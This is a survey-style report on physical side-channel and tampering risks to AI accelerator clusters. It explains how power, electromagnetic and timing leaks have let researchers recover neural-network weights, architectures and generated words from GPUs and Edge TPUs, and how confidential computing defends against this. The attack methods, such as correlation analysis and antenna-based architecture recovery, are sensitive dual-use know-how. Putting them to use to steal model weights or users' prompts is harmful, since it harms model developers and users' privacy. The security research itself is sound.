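# Physical Side Channels and Tampering Risks in AI Accelerator Clusters

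## What leaks from an AI cluster and who can get close enough to measure it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Companies train and run large AI models on clusters of thousands of these chips. An accelerator's power draw, electromagnetic emissions, heat and running time all vary with what it is computing, so someone who measures them can sometimes infer the data inside the chip. Security researchers call these unintended sources of information side channels. Accelerators also face tampering, in which someone alters the hardware or disturbs it while it runs.

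*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of side-channel attacks on neural networks, lists three things an attacker may want from a working model: its inputs (for a chatbot, the user's prompts), its architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and its parameters (mainly the weights, the numbers the model learned in training). An attacker may also want cryptographic keys, because a stolen key can decrypt stored copies of the other three.

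### From the chip to the building

NVIDIA's description of its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, updated in March 2026, gives a fair picture of a current cluster. The system is built around the Rubin GPU, which has 336 billion transistors. The GPU's package also holds up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds the chip at up to 22 terabytes a second. While a model runs, its weights are held in HBM and stream into the arithmetic circuits, which combine them with the numbers that represent the prompt. Both the weights and those numbers have to be unencrypted at that moment. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, they fall well short of the speed and scale needed to run a large model.

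The host, one step out, is the ordinary server processor that controls a group of accelerators. In this design, each host processor serves two GPUs and has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory. Weights commonly pass through the host on their way from storage, as do prompts on their way from the network. Software can also treat host memory and HBM as a single pool and move part of a model's working state (stored intermediate results for text it has already read) from the GPU to host memory. Without special protection, all of this data is readable in host memory.

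Each tray holds two host processors and four GPUs, and a rack connects 72 GPUs through switches that let any GPU reach any other. Large models need those links because their weights don't fit on one GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that today's largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion weights occupy a terabyte, which is too much for three Rubin GPUs to hold. The links therefore constantly carry intermediate results, and during training they also carry weight updates. Anyone who could read an unencrypted link would see this data directly.

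NVIDIA's standard unit of deployment is eight racks. Based on NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 40,000 GPUs with a total of 12 petabytes of HBM. The storage systems are elsewhere in the same building or in another one, and they should hold the model weights only in encrypted form. The decryption key normally stays in a key management system, a separate service that releases keys to authorized machines. When a model loads, the key or the decrypted weights must reach a processor in the rack. Other keys, used to encrypt links and sign statements about the hardware, are stored inside the processors.

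### Why computation shows on the outside

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch moves electric charge, which uses power and emits electromagnetic radiation. The number of transistors that switch depends on both the operation and the data. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives the example that adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00. A measurement of a chip's total power combines all its parts, so the effect of any one transistor is far too small to see directly, but it remains in the total as a weak correlation.

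Electromagnetic emission has the same cause, since moving charge produces a changing magnetic field, but the signal an observer can measure also depends on their position. In the near field, the region close to the source, a small probe picks up mostly signals from the circuitry beneath it. In the far field, the signal travels as a radio wave, and its power falls with the square of distance, according to IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security*. An observer twice as far away receives a quarter of the power, mixed with emissions from other nearby sources.

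Running time varies because programs can skip unnecessary steps, take different branches, or use data already in a fast cache. Changing the size or type of a neural network layer can change the running time a great deal, so timing tends to expose a model's architecture more readily than its individual weights.

Heat is the least detailed of the four. Nearly all the electrical power a chip consumes becomes heat, so temperature follows the computation, but metal and coolant warm slowly and blur rapid changes. Kocher and colleagues expected thermal and acoustic measurements to be of low quality for this sort of work.

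Power use at the level of the building shows much coarser patterns. Thousands of GPUs training one model compute and then exchange results in step, causing power ramps that NVIDIA describes as megawatt-scale. Serving users instead produces sharp bursts. Someone with a meter on the supply line might be able to distinguish training from serving, but this would reveal far less than the model's weights. NVIDIA has also added energy storage to its racks to smooth the swings and reduce strain on the electricity grid, which presumably leaves less for an outside observer to measure.

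### Why an attacker needs many traces

A trace is one recording of a physical signal while the chip computes. Sometimes a single trace is enough, for instance to distinguish the layers of a network when they show up as separate blocks of activity. The signal from an individual value is usually far below the noise, so the attacker has to repeat the measurement.

Take an invented case in which the signal has size 1 and the random noise has size 100. The attacker records the same computation *N* times, lines the traces up and averages them. The signal is identical in every trace, so it stays at 1. The noise pushes some traces up and others down, and it partly cancels:

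noise after averaging = 100 / √*N*

After 100 traces, the noise falls to 10. After 10,000 it is 1, equal to the signal, and after a million it is 0.1 and the signal is clear. The square root also helps defenders, because an attacker facing ten times more noise needs a hundred times more traces.

Averaging works only if the secret recurs in every trace, the traces line up in time, and the noise is random. Weights meet the first condition well because a deployed model uses the same ones for every request, but a prompt may pass through only once. Alignment is harder on large systems. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists varying input sizes, mixed number formats and hardware scheduling among the causes of irregular traces from neural networks.

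The size of the secret also affects how hard it is to steal. A common type of cryptographic key has 128 bits, and an attacker with good traces can test it one byte at a time, with 256 possible values for each of 16 bytes. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, so noise that would barely delay the theft of a key could make copying the whole model infeasible. Stealing a key may also be an easier way to get the weights.

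### Listening, tampering and what each one breaks

Passive measurement is difficult to detect because the attacker only records what the machine leaks and does not alter the computation. Tampering is an active attack, in which the attacker might insert a circuit between a processor and its memory, replace a component, or disturb the voltage until the chip makes errors. Mohammadi and colleagues observe that active attacks can expose things that passive ones cannot, but often leave detectable marks.

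An attacker can break secrecy by learning the weights, a prompt or a key, or break integrity by changing the weights, the software or the results without the owner noticing. Passive measurement threatens only secrecy, but tampering can threaten both, since a circuit on a memory line might copy data, alter it, or feed the processor an out-of-date version.

### Who can get close enough

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do and what a defense guarantees against that attacker. Threat models for AI clusters differ mainly in what access the attacker has.

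A remote user, who has only an account, can choose inputs, send them repeatedly and time the replies, but gets no power or electromagnetic signal. A co-located tenant, who rents part of the same machine, can also run a program that measures the delays when it competes with the victim's program for caches or GPU time. This doesn't require breaking the isolation between customers. Mohammadi and colleagues treat it as one of the main exposures of shared clouds. It matters less to a developer that has exclusive use of whole racks.

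Someone in the next room or across the street can try to pick up signals with an antenna or a connection to the wiring. *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, gives ranges of half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. Those figures, which come from electromechanical cipher equipment, show that walls and fences do not necessarily contain a signal, but they are very little evidence of whether anyone could pick out one accelerator among 40,000.

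Technicians and suppliers can touch the hardware. A technician could place a probe or swap a part during ordinary maintenance, which is getting quicker. NVIDIA says assembling a compute tray now takes about five minutes, down from more than an hour and a half for the previous generation. Shorter visits leave less time for tampering, but they also make it easier to pass off as routine work. A supplier may be able to tamper without visiting the data center, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic include hardware replaced or modified before delivery among the risks they list.

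The operator has nearly complete access. It owns the building, controls the host software and can measure a machine for months. *Security Model*, documentation from the AI developer Cohere, describes the infrastructure provider as able to read anything in host memory unless confidential computing prevents it. The operator often owns the model too, in which case it wants to protect the weights. The operator becomes a possible attacker when a developer places its model in someone else's data center, or when a customer sends private data to the developer or the operator.

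A state can use legal orders or pressure to make an honest operator act dishonestly. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a provider cannot hand over user queries that it cannot read, even under subpoena. That holds against a demand for records, but a government that can order an operator to let in government engineers also gains the operator's physical access. The protection then depends on how well the hardware withstands people with time and instruments.

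Confidential computing is the main technical answer to an untrusted operator. It uses hardware protection meant to keep data secret and unaltered even from whoever runs the machine's software. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory even the operating system cannot read. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual computer running inside a TEE. Attestation lets a remote user check which software the machine started. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of that software, signs it with a built-in key and sends the user the signed statement. A model's owner can then have the key management system release the decryption key only to a machine whose statement matches the approved software. Anthropic cites weight security and user privacy as reasons to run models this way, and NVIDIA now offers confidential computing across a whole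 rack, with encrypted links between the chips. Under the usual threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still count side channels and physical access among the remaining risks, and they accept that the technology's guarantees may not cover some risks of this kind.

### From cipher machines to neural networks

The study of these leaks began by accident during the Second World War, when a researcher at Bell Laboratories was testing an encryption device for teletypewriters and noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped. The researcher could read the unencrypted message from the spikes. The US Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work in the field, so Bell's engineers set up across the street from one of its cipher centers in New York, about 80 feet away, and recorded for an hour.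 Three or four hours later they had recovered roughly 75% of the unencrypted text.

Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering the wires, and masking the signal by hiding it among others. The Army found the shielded machine too hot and too hard to maintain, and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. By NSA's account, the problem was then largely forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. The rules that followed called for 200 feet of controlled ground in every direction, or at least ten machines running at once. An NSA historian calls the 200 feet arbitrary. TEMPEST, the cover name for the problem, now also refers to the official standards for limiting emissions.

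Public research took off in the 1990s. In 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that running times could reveal an entire secret key, far more than intuition suggested. Some encryption programs did an extra multiplication for each 1 in the key and skipped it for each 0, so an attacker could guess the bits in order and keep the guesses that best explained the measured times. Three years later, *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, described a similar attack using measurements of power consumption. The attacker sorts the power traces into two groups according to a guess about part of the key, then compares the averages. A right guess leaves a spike in the difference between the averages, which fades if the guess is wrong because the traces are sorted more or less at random. The researchers had extracted keys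 from almost 50 products.

Neural networks became a target about two decades later. In *I Know What You See*, Wei and colleagues (2018) recovered images of handwritten digits from the power use of a neural network accelerator built on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) worked with two kinds of microcontroller, the small processors found in appliances. They recovered the number of layers and neurons in a small network, its activation functions (the simple formulas applied to each neuron's output) and its weights. Once they knew the network, they could recover its input from a single trace.

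Results from microcontrollers can't be assumed to hold for data center GPUs, which do thousands of things at once where a microcontroller does roughly one. Horváth and colleagues tabulated 27 physical attacks on neural networks published up to early 2024. Six targeted GPUs, and none targeted a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

The public evidence includes measurements from probes on the chip and antennas farther away, power and temperature readings available to software, and timing studies. It also includes analyses of confidential computing designs, tampering experiments, documented cases, cost benchmarks and expert judgments. How far any of it applies to a data center running a frontier model depends on what hardware the investigators examined, what access they had, and what they recovered.

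## Probe measurements on the chip: recovering model weights

The most detailed public results come from researchers who placed a small electromagnetic probe next to a working chip. On GPUs, they have recovered complete sets of weights, but only from small chips and only from a network's first layer or two. In their 2024 survey, Horváth and colleagues found that every published attack on weights used differential power analysis, which Kocher, Jaffe and Jun had introduced to extract cryptographic keys. For neural networks, attackers mostly use a version called correlation analysis.

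### Correlation analysis

A neural network layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. A chip can't do this in one step, so it keeps a running total in a register, a tiny storage location inside the processor. Each time a new total overwrites the old one, some of the register's bits flip, and each flip uses a little power. Someone who knows the input can predict how many bits would flip for any guess at the weight.

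Suppose the weight is an 8-bit number, with 256 possible values. The attacker records the chip's signal while it processes thousands of different known inputs. To test the guess "17", the attacker calculates how many bits would flip with each input, which gives a list of predicted highs and lows. Each of the other 255 guesses gives its own list. The list for the true weight should rise and fall with the recorded signal most closely. The attacker keeps that value, uses it to calculate the next running total, and goes on to the next weight.

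The usual measure of the match is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If *p* is the predicted signal in each trace, *m* is the measured signal, and *p̄* and *m̄* are their averages, then

*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²]

The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

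According to Horváth and colleagues, researchers in this literature assume that the attacker knows the inputs and the model's architecture, has an identical device to practice on, and faces no countermeasures on the target. Other researchers have recovered the architecture separately, in some cases with an antenna. Most of the attacks on weights in the survey were demonstrated on a single filter of nine weights.

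### BarraCUDA: the first weights from a GPU

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) appear to have been the first to recover weights from a GPU with a probe, in *BarraCUDA*. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Péter Horváth of Radboud University is also the first author of the 2024 survey. The team targeted the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA boards for running models inside products such as cameras and drones. Both ran versions of EfficientNet-B0, an image recognition network with millions of parameters.

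| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked successfully | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

At six minutes per parameter, one machine would need about 40 days to recover all 9,564 parameters, but the attacker could easily split the work among many machines. The attacker can also use the same traces for more than one weight, so there is no need to record new ones for each.

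The researchers had a lot of control over the boards. They removed the heat sinks, cooled the chips with an external fan, and used a practice device to learn which moments in a trace corresponded to which weights. They also gave the network random weights instead of trained ones.

The team could not recover the second layer's weights on the Orin Nano, because each running total depended on four 8-bit weights at once, which meant testing about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. The team considered a full extraction beyond its own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. It also expected that deeper layers of the 16-bit network would need no more traces than the first two. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

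### Kraken: Tensor Cores and chosen inputs

BarraCUDA recovered weights from computations on the GPU's general-purpose cores, but large models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, specialized circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that weights leak from computations on these circuits too. It again used a Jetson Orin Nano, running a two-layer network with 32 filters of nine weights in each layer, and recovered all 288 weights of the first layer.

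The team improved the method in two ways, both of which use the fact that a neural network applies the same weight to many inputs. NVIDIA GPUs run threads (separate strands of a program) in synchronized groups of 32. The earlier attack predicted the signal from one thread and treated the rest as noise. In a Tensor Core operation, however, several threads use the same weight at the same moment. In this network the chip multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the team predicted the combined signal from all 16. This parallelism made the weight easier to find.

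The second improvement combines different moments in the same trace. A filter reuses its weights as it slides across an image, so each trace gives the attacker several measurements of the same weight. In one example that combined three such moments, the correct value of a weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

Kraken's overall gain in efficiency is harder to determine. Kraken reports two different averages for its first improvement, 300,000 traces and 100,000, and compares them with the millions that BarraCUDA required. But BarraCUDA needed millions mostly because the weights on the older Jetson Nano were 16-bit. With 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, it needed only 300,000 on average. For comparable weights, Kraken's first improvement may therefore have reduced the number of traces threefold or not at all. Kraken is still a better guide to current hardware, because its results come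 from Tensor Cores and a higher clock speed.

As with BarraCUDA's second layer, each observable result depended on four weights. The researchers chose inputs with three of the four values set to zero, which left one weight to guess. They expect that an attack on all four weights together would need more traces.

This trick doesn't work on language models. A language model first replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with a fixed list of numbers from a table, so a user who chooses the words still can't set those numbers to zero. Horvath and colleagues say an attacker would instead have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, but they don't know exactly how those circuits add up their partial results.

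### A language model from one meter away

In a separate experiment, the Kraken team moved the antenna away from the chip and targeted Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, running on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. By the standard formula, the far field of a source the size of this chip starts only about a centimeter away. The researchers warn that the radiation may be coming from other parts of the card, which would put the boundary somewhere else.

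They first checked for any leakage at all. They recorded one set of traces with a particular weight held constant and another with that weight changing at random, and found statistical differences between the sets. This shows that the signal depended on the weight, but not that anyone could work out the weight's value.

To recover weights, the team ran correlation analysis on traces recorded from 100 cm away, through glass. Each result in the GPU's registers depended on eight weights, and the team assumed it already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. It tested one weight from each of three matrices in the model, using 2 million traces (4,000 inputs recorded 500 times each). The correct value ranked first among the candidates in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Blind guessing would rank it about halfway down the list on average, so the signal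 was real, but the attack identified only one of the three weights outright. At 25 cm without the glass, half as many traces gave better results.

Horvath and colleagues estimate that without the seven known weights, the search would grow to up to 44 bits per weight, or about 18 trillion combinations, and even this assumes the attacker can hold the other seven inputs constant. They describe the attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical to exploit, and add that metal shielding would stop it. Less detailed information was much easier to get, and the number of tokens the model generated was plainly visible in the signal.

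Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief may not need every weight. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Someone who has downloaded the public model would only have to steal the extra weights. This is a good argument about those companies, but it doesn't apply to a frontier developer that keeps its base model secret. The researchers accept that an attacker would then need all of the weights.

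### Why one layer is not a whole model

To recover the weights of any layer after the first, an attacker must know the output of the layer before it. *BarraCUDA* suggested that the number of traces needed would stay about the same from layer to layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *BarraCUDA*, shows in a simulation that the number grows steeply with depth.

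The simulated attacker gets a noise-free reading of how many bits flip at each step, which is impossible in practice. Fewer than ten traces are then enough to recover a complete key for AES, the standard encryption method. But for an image network with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, the recovered weights still had errors after 150,000 traces.

Rounding makes exact weights harder to recover. A 16-bit floating-point number has a limited number of digits, so the gap between representable numbers widens as the numbers get larger. The gap is about 0.001 just above 1 and about 0.008 just above 8. As a layer adds up its products, the running total tends to grow, and eventually the chip rounds the totals for the true weight and its nearest neighbor to the same number. A trace in which this happens can't help the attacker choose between the two weights, however clean the measurement.

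The other difficulty is that a network discards information from layer to layer. An image classifier reduces a detailed picture to a single label, so the values in its deeper layers vary less, and correlation analysis depends on that variation. For VGG-11, a larger image network, Qaiss and colleagues needed about 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

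They also found that random weights are a poor substitute for trained ones. In a network initialized like BarraCUDA's, the numbers soon grew too large for the 16-bit format, and recovery failed completely in the later layers. The attack got much further into a trained network, especially when the inputs were real images rather than random noise. Using random weights therefore doesn't undermine BarraCUDA's results for the first two layers, but those results provide little evidence about the rest of a network.

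A thief might settle for a copy that works about as well as the original, which is much easier to obtain. For the eight-layer network, 5,000 noise-free traces produced a copy with the same accuracy. VGG-11, with 11 layers, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to recover, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing for the attempt cost over $5,000. Depth mattered more than the number of weights in these tests, since ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 (about 11 million against 9.7 million).

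In their 2024 survey, Horváth and colleagues were more pessimistic about imperfect copies. They added random errors to the weights of several image networks and found that even tiny errors could ruin a network. MobileNet, for example, kept its accuracy above 78% only when the correlation between the copied and original weights was above 0.9994. Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack itself, whose errors are often a single step in the last digit, and found that later rounding removes many of them. Their test is closer to the copy a thief would get, so Horváth and colleagues probably overstated this obstacle.

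Noise is still a serious problem. Qaiss and colleagues found that even a small amount could multiply the number of traces needed by a hundred. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces, about as many as BarraCUDA needed for 16-bit weights. They conclude that nobody yet knows how to recover a whole model exactly under realistic conditions.

Stealing only part of a model could still be useful. When the researchers kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the others, they needed much less training data to match the original model. All of these results are for image classifiers, and the simulation didn't address whether the numbers inside a large language model lose variety in the same way.

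### Architectures, images and words

The best-known probe attack on a Google chip targeted the architecture of models, not their weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked the Edge TPU, a small accelerator for running models inside devices, on one of Google's Coral development boards. Google had not published the chip's internal design, so the team treated it as a black box.

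Each layer leaves a characteristic pattern in the electromagnetic signal. Earlier attacks trained a classifier to recognize the patterns of familiar networks, and failed on unfamiliar ones. Kurian and colleagues ran candidate layers on the device during the attack, compared their patterns with the target model's, and kept the closest match before moving on to the next layer. Identifying each layer from 5,530 possible configurations took about three hours.

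The researchers tried this on 18 image-processing models with 28 to 242 layers, and recovered the details of the layers with an average accuracy of 99.91%. The mistakes were small. In one model, they estimated that a layer had 963 nodes when it had 965. The method could not always tell which earlier layers fed into a later one, so the team assumed an attacker would guess some of the connections correctly. The attacker must also be able to load other models onto the same device. The researchers removed the cooling fan and heat sink to get the probe closer. They reported the vulnerability to Google.

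There appears to be no public study of this kind on the data center TPUs that Google uses for large models. Other recent work is also about the Edge TPU, including *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which covers adding protection to existing chips. The two kinds of TPU differ so much in size and power that results from the smaller Edge TPU are weak evidence about the data center chips.

In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed the images that an Edge TPU was processing. They contrast edge devices with data centers, where they consider attacks that require physical access infeasible. That is reasonable for an outside attacker, but less so when the attacker is the operator or a technician.

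A language model's text can leak in a similar way. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, while its CPU ran Llama 3.2 1B. From one unlabeled trace at a time, they identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 health- and privacy-related words the model had produced.

They also estimated the model's hidden state, the list of 2,048 numbers it uses to choose the next token. Because the model's weights are public, they could then use this estimate to rank the possible next tokens. For words they had not trained on, the correct token was among the top 100 of about 128,000 in 67% of cases. They used the same estimate to reconstruct the general meaning of prompts.

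The team made the attack easier by fixing the processor's clock speed, collecting 120,750 traces for the 50 words, and using a prompt that put the target word in the same position each time. But the attack needs much less information than stealing weights does, and it doesn't require thousands of traces from the victim that contain the secret. An attacker with a probe may therefore find it easier to breach a user's privacy than to steal a developer's weights, at least where the model is public or belongs to the attacker.

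### How a frontier cluster differs

The Orin Nano's GPU has eight streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which NVIDIA groups its cores. Kraken found leakage at all eight, though not every block revealed every weight. Data center GPUs have many more blocks, so a probe over one part of such a chip would pick up only some of the relevant work, along with noise from the rest of the chip. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues expected that an attacker would have to locate and scan every block on a large GPU, possibly with several probes at once. They thought the attack would extend to such chips with more effort, but they didn't test one.

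Cooling is a more immediate obstacle. The Orin Nano has no metal lid over its silicon, and a fan is enough to keep the chip running once the heat sink is off. Kraken warns that removing the heat sink from even a desktop card like the RTX 4090 could damage the card or make it overheat and shut down, which might expose the attacker. Accelerators in a liquid-cooled rack sit under metal plates that carry coolant, and the chips can't run for days without these plates. The plates may not block every signal, since BarraCUDA also measured usable leakage beside the chip. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement on a data center board.

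It is less clear how much protection such a chip gets from doing more work at once. When Horvath and colleagues had the Orin Nano process 16 images at once instead of one, the number of traces needed rose from about 300,000 to 500,000. They attributed the modest increase to the small GPU, which can run only a limited number of threads at once and so takes longer to process a bigger batch. A large GPU would do more of that work simultaneously. Kraken, however, benefited from simultaneous operations that shared the same weight, and serving many users with one model involves many such operations.

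Each of the probe attacks above also targeted a chip that held the entire network. When a frontier model is split across many accelerators, a probe beside one of them could reveal at most that chip's share of the weights.

The researchers also knew exactly what inputs their chips were processing, and for 8-bit weights they usually chose them. A cluster that serves the public mixes requests from many customers, and a technician with a hidden probe would not know their contents. An operator could clear a machine of other traffic and send its own prompts. That would give it known inputs, but not the freely chosen numbers that Kraken relied on, because the model's lookup table would still convert the prompts into numbers.

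The largest difference is the number of weights to recover. BarraCUDA recovered at most 9,564 parameters, and Kraken recovered 288. A model with a trillion weights has about 3.5 billion times as many as Kraken recovered, spread across far more layers than the one or two that anyone has successfully attacked on a GPU. The trend toward smaller number formats helps an attacker somewhat. Horváth and colleagues noted that 8-bit floating-point weights leave fewer values to test than 16-bit ones, but the number of weights stays the same.

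## Measurements at a distance: recovering a model's architecture

A probe has to sit next to the chip, but an attacker can recover a model's architecture from much farther away. Researchers first did this using the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, and later using radio signals measured several meters away. They tested graphics cards in ordinary computers, which is far from showing that the attack would work in a data center.

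### Why the radio signal follows the layers

A GPU's memory runs on a clock, an electrical signal that switches billions of times a second. The wiring that carries this signal also radiates it as a radio wave. When the GPU reads from memory or writes to it, the strength of the wave changes. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, describe this as amplitude modulation, the method by which AM radio carries sound. In simplified form, at time *t*:

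received signal(*t*) = clock wave(*t*) × memory activity(*t*)

A receiver can graph how busy the memory was from moment to moment by tracking changes in the strength of the clock wave. Without those changes, the wave would contain no information about the model.

GPU makers slightly vary the clock's frequency to comply with limits on radio interference. This spreads the emitted energy over a wider band and lowers its peak, but Liang and colleagues could still make out the pattern of memory activity after reversing the spreading in software.

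The signal's pattern reflects the architecture because a GPU usually computes a network's layers one after another. For each step, it runs a small program that reads the inputs and weights from memory, does the arithmetic and writes back the results. Different types of layer access memory in different patterns. The GPU must finish each step before it starts the next, and the signal drops briefly in between. An observer can use the drops to find where layers begin and end, the signal's shape between them to guess each layer's type, and the duration to estimate its size. In one set of measurements by Liang and colleagues, each doubling of the number of filters in a layer, from 32 up to 256, nearly doubled the duration.

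### Why architecture is easier to recover than weights

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* that the signal from a GPU's power cable depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but hardly at all on the numbers the GPU was multiplying. A layer occupies many of the GPU's cores at once, often for milliseconds, while a single weight influences a few bit flips that last for one clock cycle. ModelSpy, the most recent attack at a distance, reduces its recordings to one point per tenth of a millisecond. This is detailed enough to show a layer but far too coarse to show a weight, because a GPU running at 2 gigahertz goes through 200,000 clock cycles between points.

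A model's architecture and its weights also show up best in different emissions. In the Kraken experiments, Horvath and colleagues found that a graphics card's memory radiated much more strongly than its core clock. They still used the core signal to look for weights, because the core is closer to where the GPU handles individual values. They needed 2 million traces to test three weights from a meter away, whereas ModelSpy's recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

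The attacker also has fewer plausible architectures to consider, because designers tend to reuse a few filter sizes and each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input. These constraints often let the attacker spot and correct a bad guess.

### From the power cable to the next room

Maia and colleagues (USENIX Security 2022) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a GPU's power cable, where the field grows with the current the GPU draws. They trained a neural network on signals from 500 known networks, then used it to infer which operation an unknown network was running at each moment. Other neural networks estimated each layer's settings, such as filter size. A final calculation adjusted these estimates until the layers fit together.

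The attacker needed only one recording and had to know the input's size but not its contents. The GPU also had to process enough inputs at once to give a clear signal. The team recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 randomly generated test networks.

On one GPU, the labels were correct for 96.8% of the individual measurements. This figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because three-quarters of the measurements came from convolution layers, the long filtering steps typical of image networks, which are easy to recognize. When the system labeled a measurement "average pooling", a short and less common step, it was right only 37% of the time.

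Liang and colleagues recorded the memory-clock signal of an RTX 2080, a desktop graphics card, from two meters away, both in the open and through a 16-centimeter drywall partition. They then identified the layers of two well-known image networks in the recordings by eye. Convolution layers were distinct, but several shorter steps looked alike or were hard to see. The team called these results preliminary and gave no accuracy score. They presumably also knew which network was running, which makes this weaker evidence than a blind test. Their abstract mentions a range of several meters, but all the traces they show were recorded at two meters.

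ModelSpy, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues describe in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, goes much further. It works on networks it hasn't seen before, using a neural network that considers the whole recording before identifying each part. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026.

A system like this needs many labeled examples, and labeling radio recordings is slow because the receiver and the GPU are not synchronized. The team therefore trained it mostly on logs of memory activity, which NVIDIA's profiling software can collect and label automatically on the attacker's own computer. The logs resemble the radio signal closely enough that the system then needed only a smaller set of real recordings. Of the 141,000 runs in the dataset, 115,000 are memory logs and 26,000 are radio recordings, half of them for testing. Training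 on the logs before the recordings raised accuracy on layers from 92.5% to 97.6%.

The team tested 260 unfamiliar networks on five consumer GPUs, usually from one meter away. The GPUs date from 2020 to 2023, although KAIST's press release, *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, calls them the latest.

The 97.6% is the share of time steps that ModelSpy labeled correctly, so layers that run longer count for more. A stricter measure is the number of layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the recovered sequence, divided by its true length. This averaged 0.14, or about 14 corrections per 100 layers. It was 0.09 for variants of BERT, an early language model, and 0.20 for the image network ResNet-101. When the team applied Maia and colleagues' method to the same radio recordings, the average was 0.49.

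ModelSpy also estimated 94.0% of the layer settings correctly. To check whether the remaining errors mattered, Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image networks from their signals and trained them on the original data. The copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. But this is a fairly loose test of similarity, because a copy can evidently perform well without being exact. In the same kind of test by Maia and colleagues, copies of a network called AlexNet scored more than three points higher than the original.

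### Where ModelSpy's accuracy falls

The team varied the conditions on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, testing 100 unfamiliar networks at a time. Only the comparison between GPU generations used all five cards.

| Condition | Layers | Layer settings |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Five meters away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
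| Seven meters away | 42.3% | not stated |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point one meter from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point two meters from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Trained on a different GPU generation (average) | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Trained on PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

Walls made little difference, but accuracy on layers more than halved when the distance increased from five meters to seven. Xiao and colleagues give six meters as the working range. They don't say how far away the receiver was in the wall tests, so the results don't show that the attack works through concrete at six meters. They also mention a preliminary test from more than ten meters with a larger antenna, but don't give its accuracy.

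The Wi-Fi result shows that an ordinary transmitter can interfere with the measurements if it is close enough and uses a nearby frequency. Moving it one meter farther away removed most of the effect. This is useful for designing a jammer, but ordinary office Wi-Fi is unlikely to provide protection.

Not knowing the victim's equipment is a bigger problem for an attacker. Accuracy held up better between GPUs of the same generation, averaging 91.6% for the older cards and 85.5% for the newer ones. Accuracy also depends on software. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common toolkits for running neural networks, carry out the same layer in different ways, and ModelSpy did poorly when it was trained on PyTorch alone. Training on both brought accuracy back to 95% or more.

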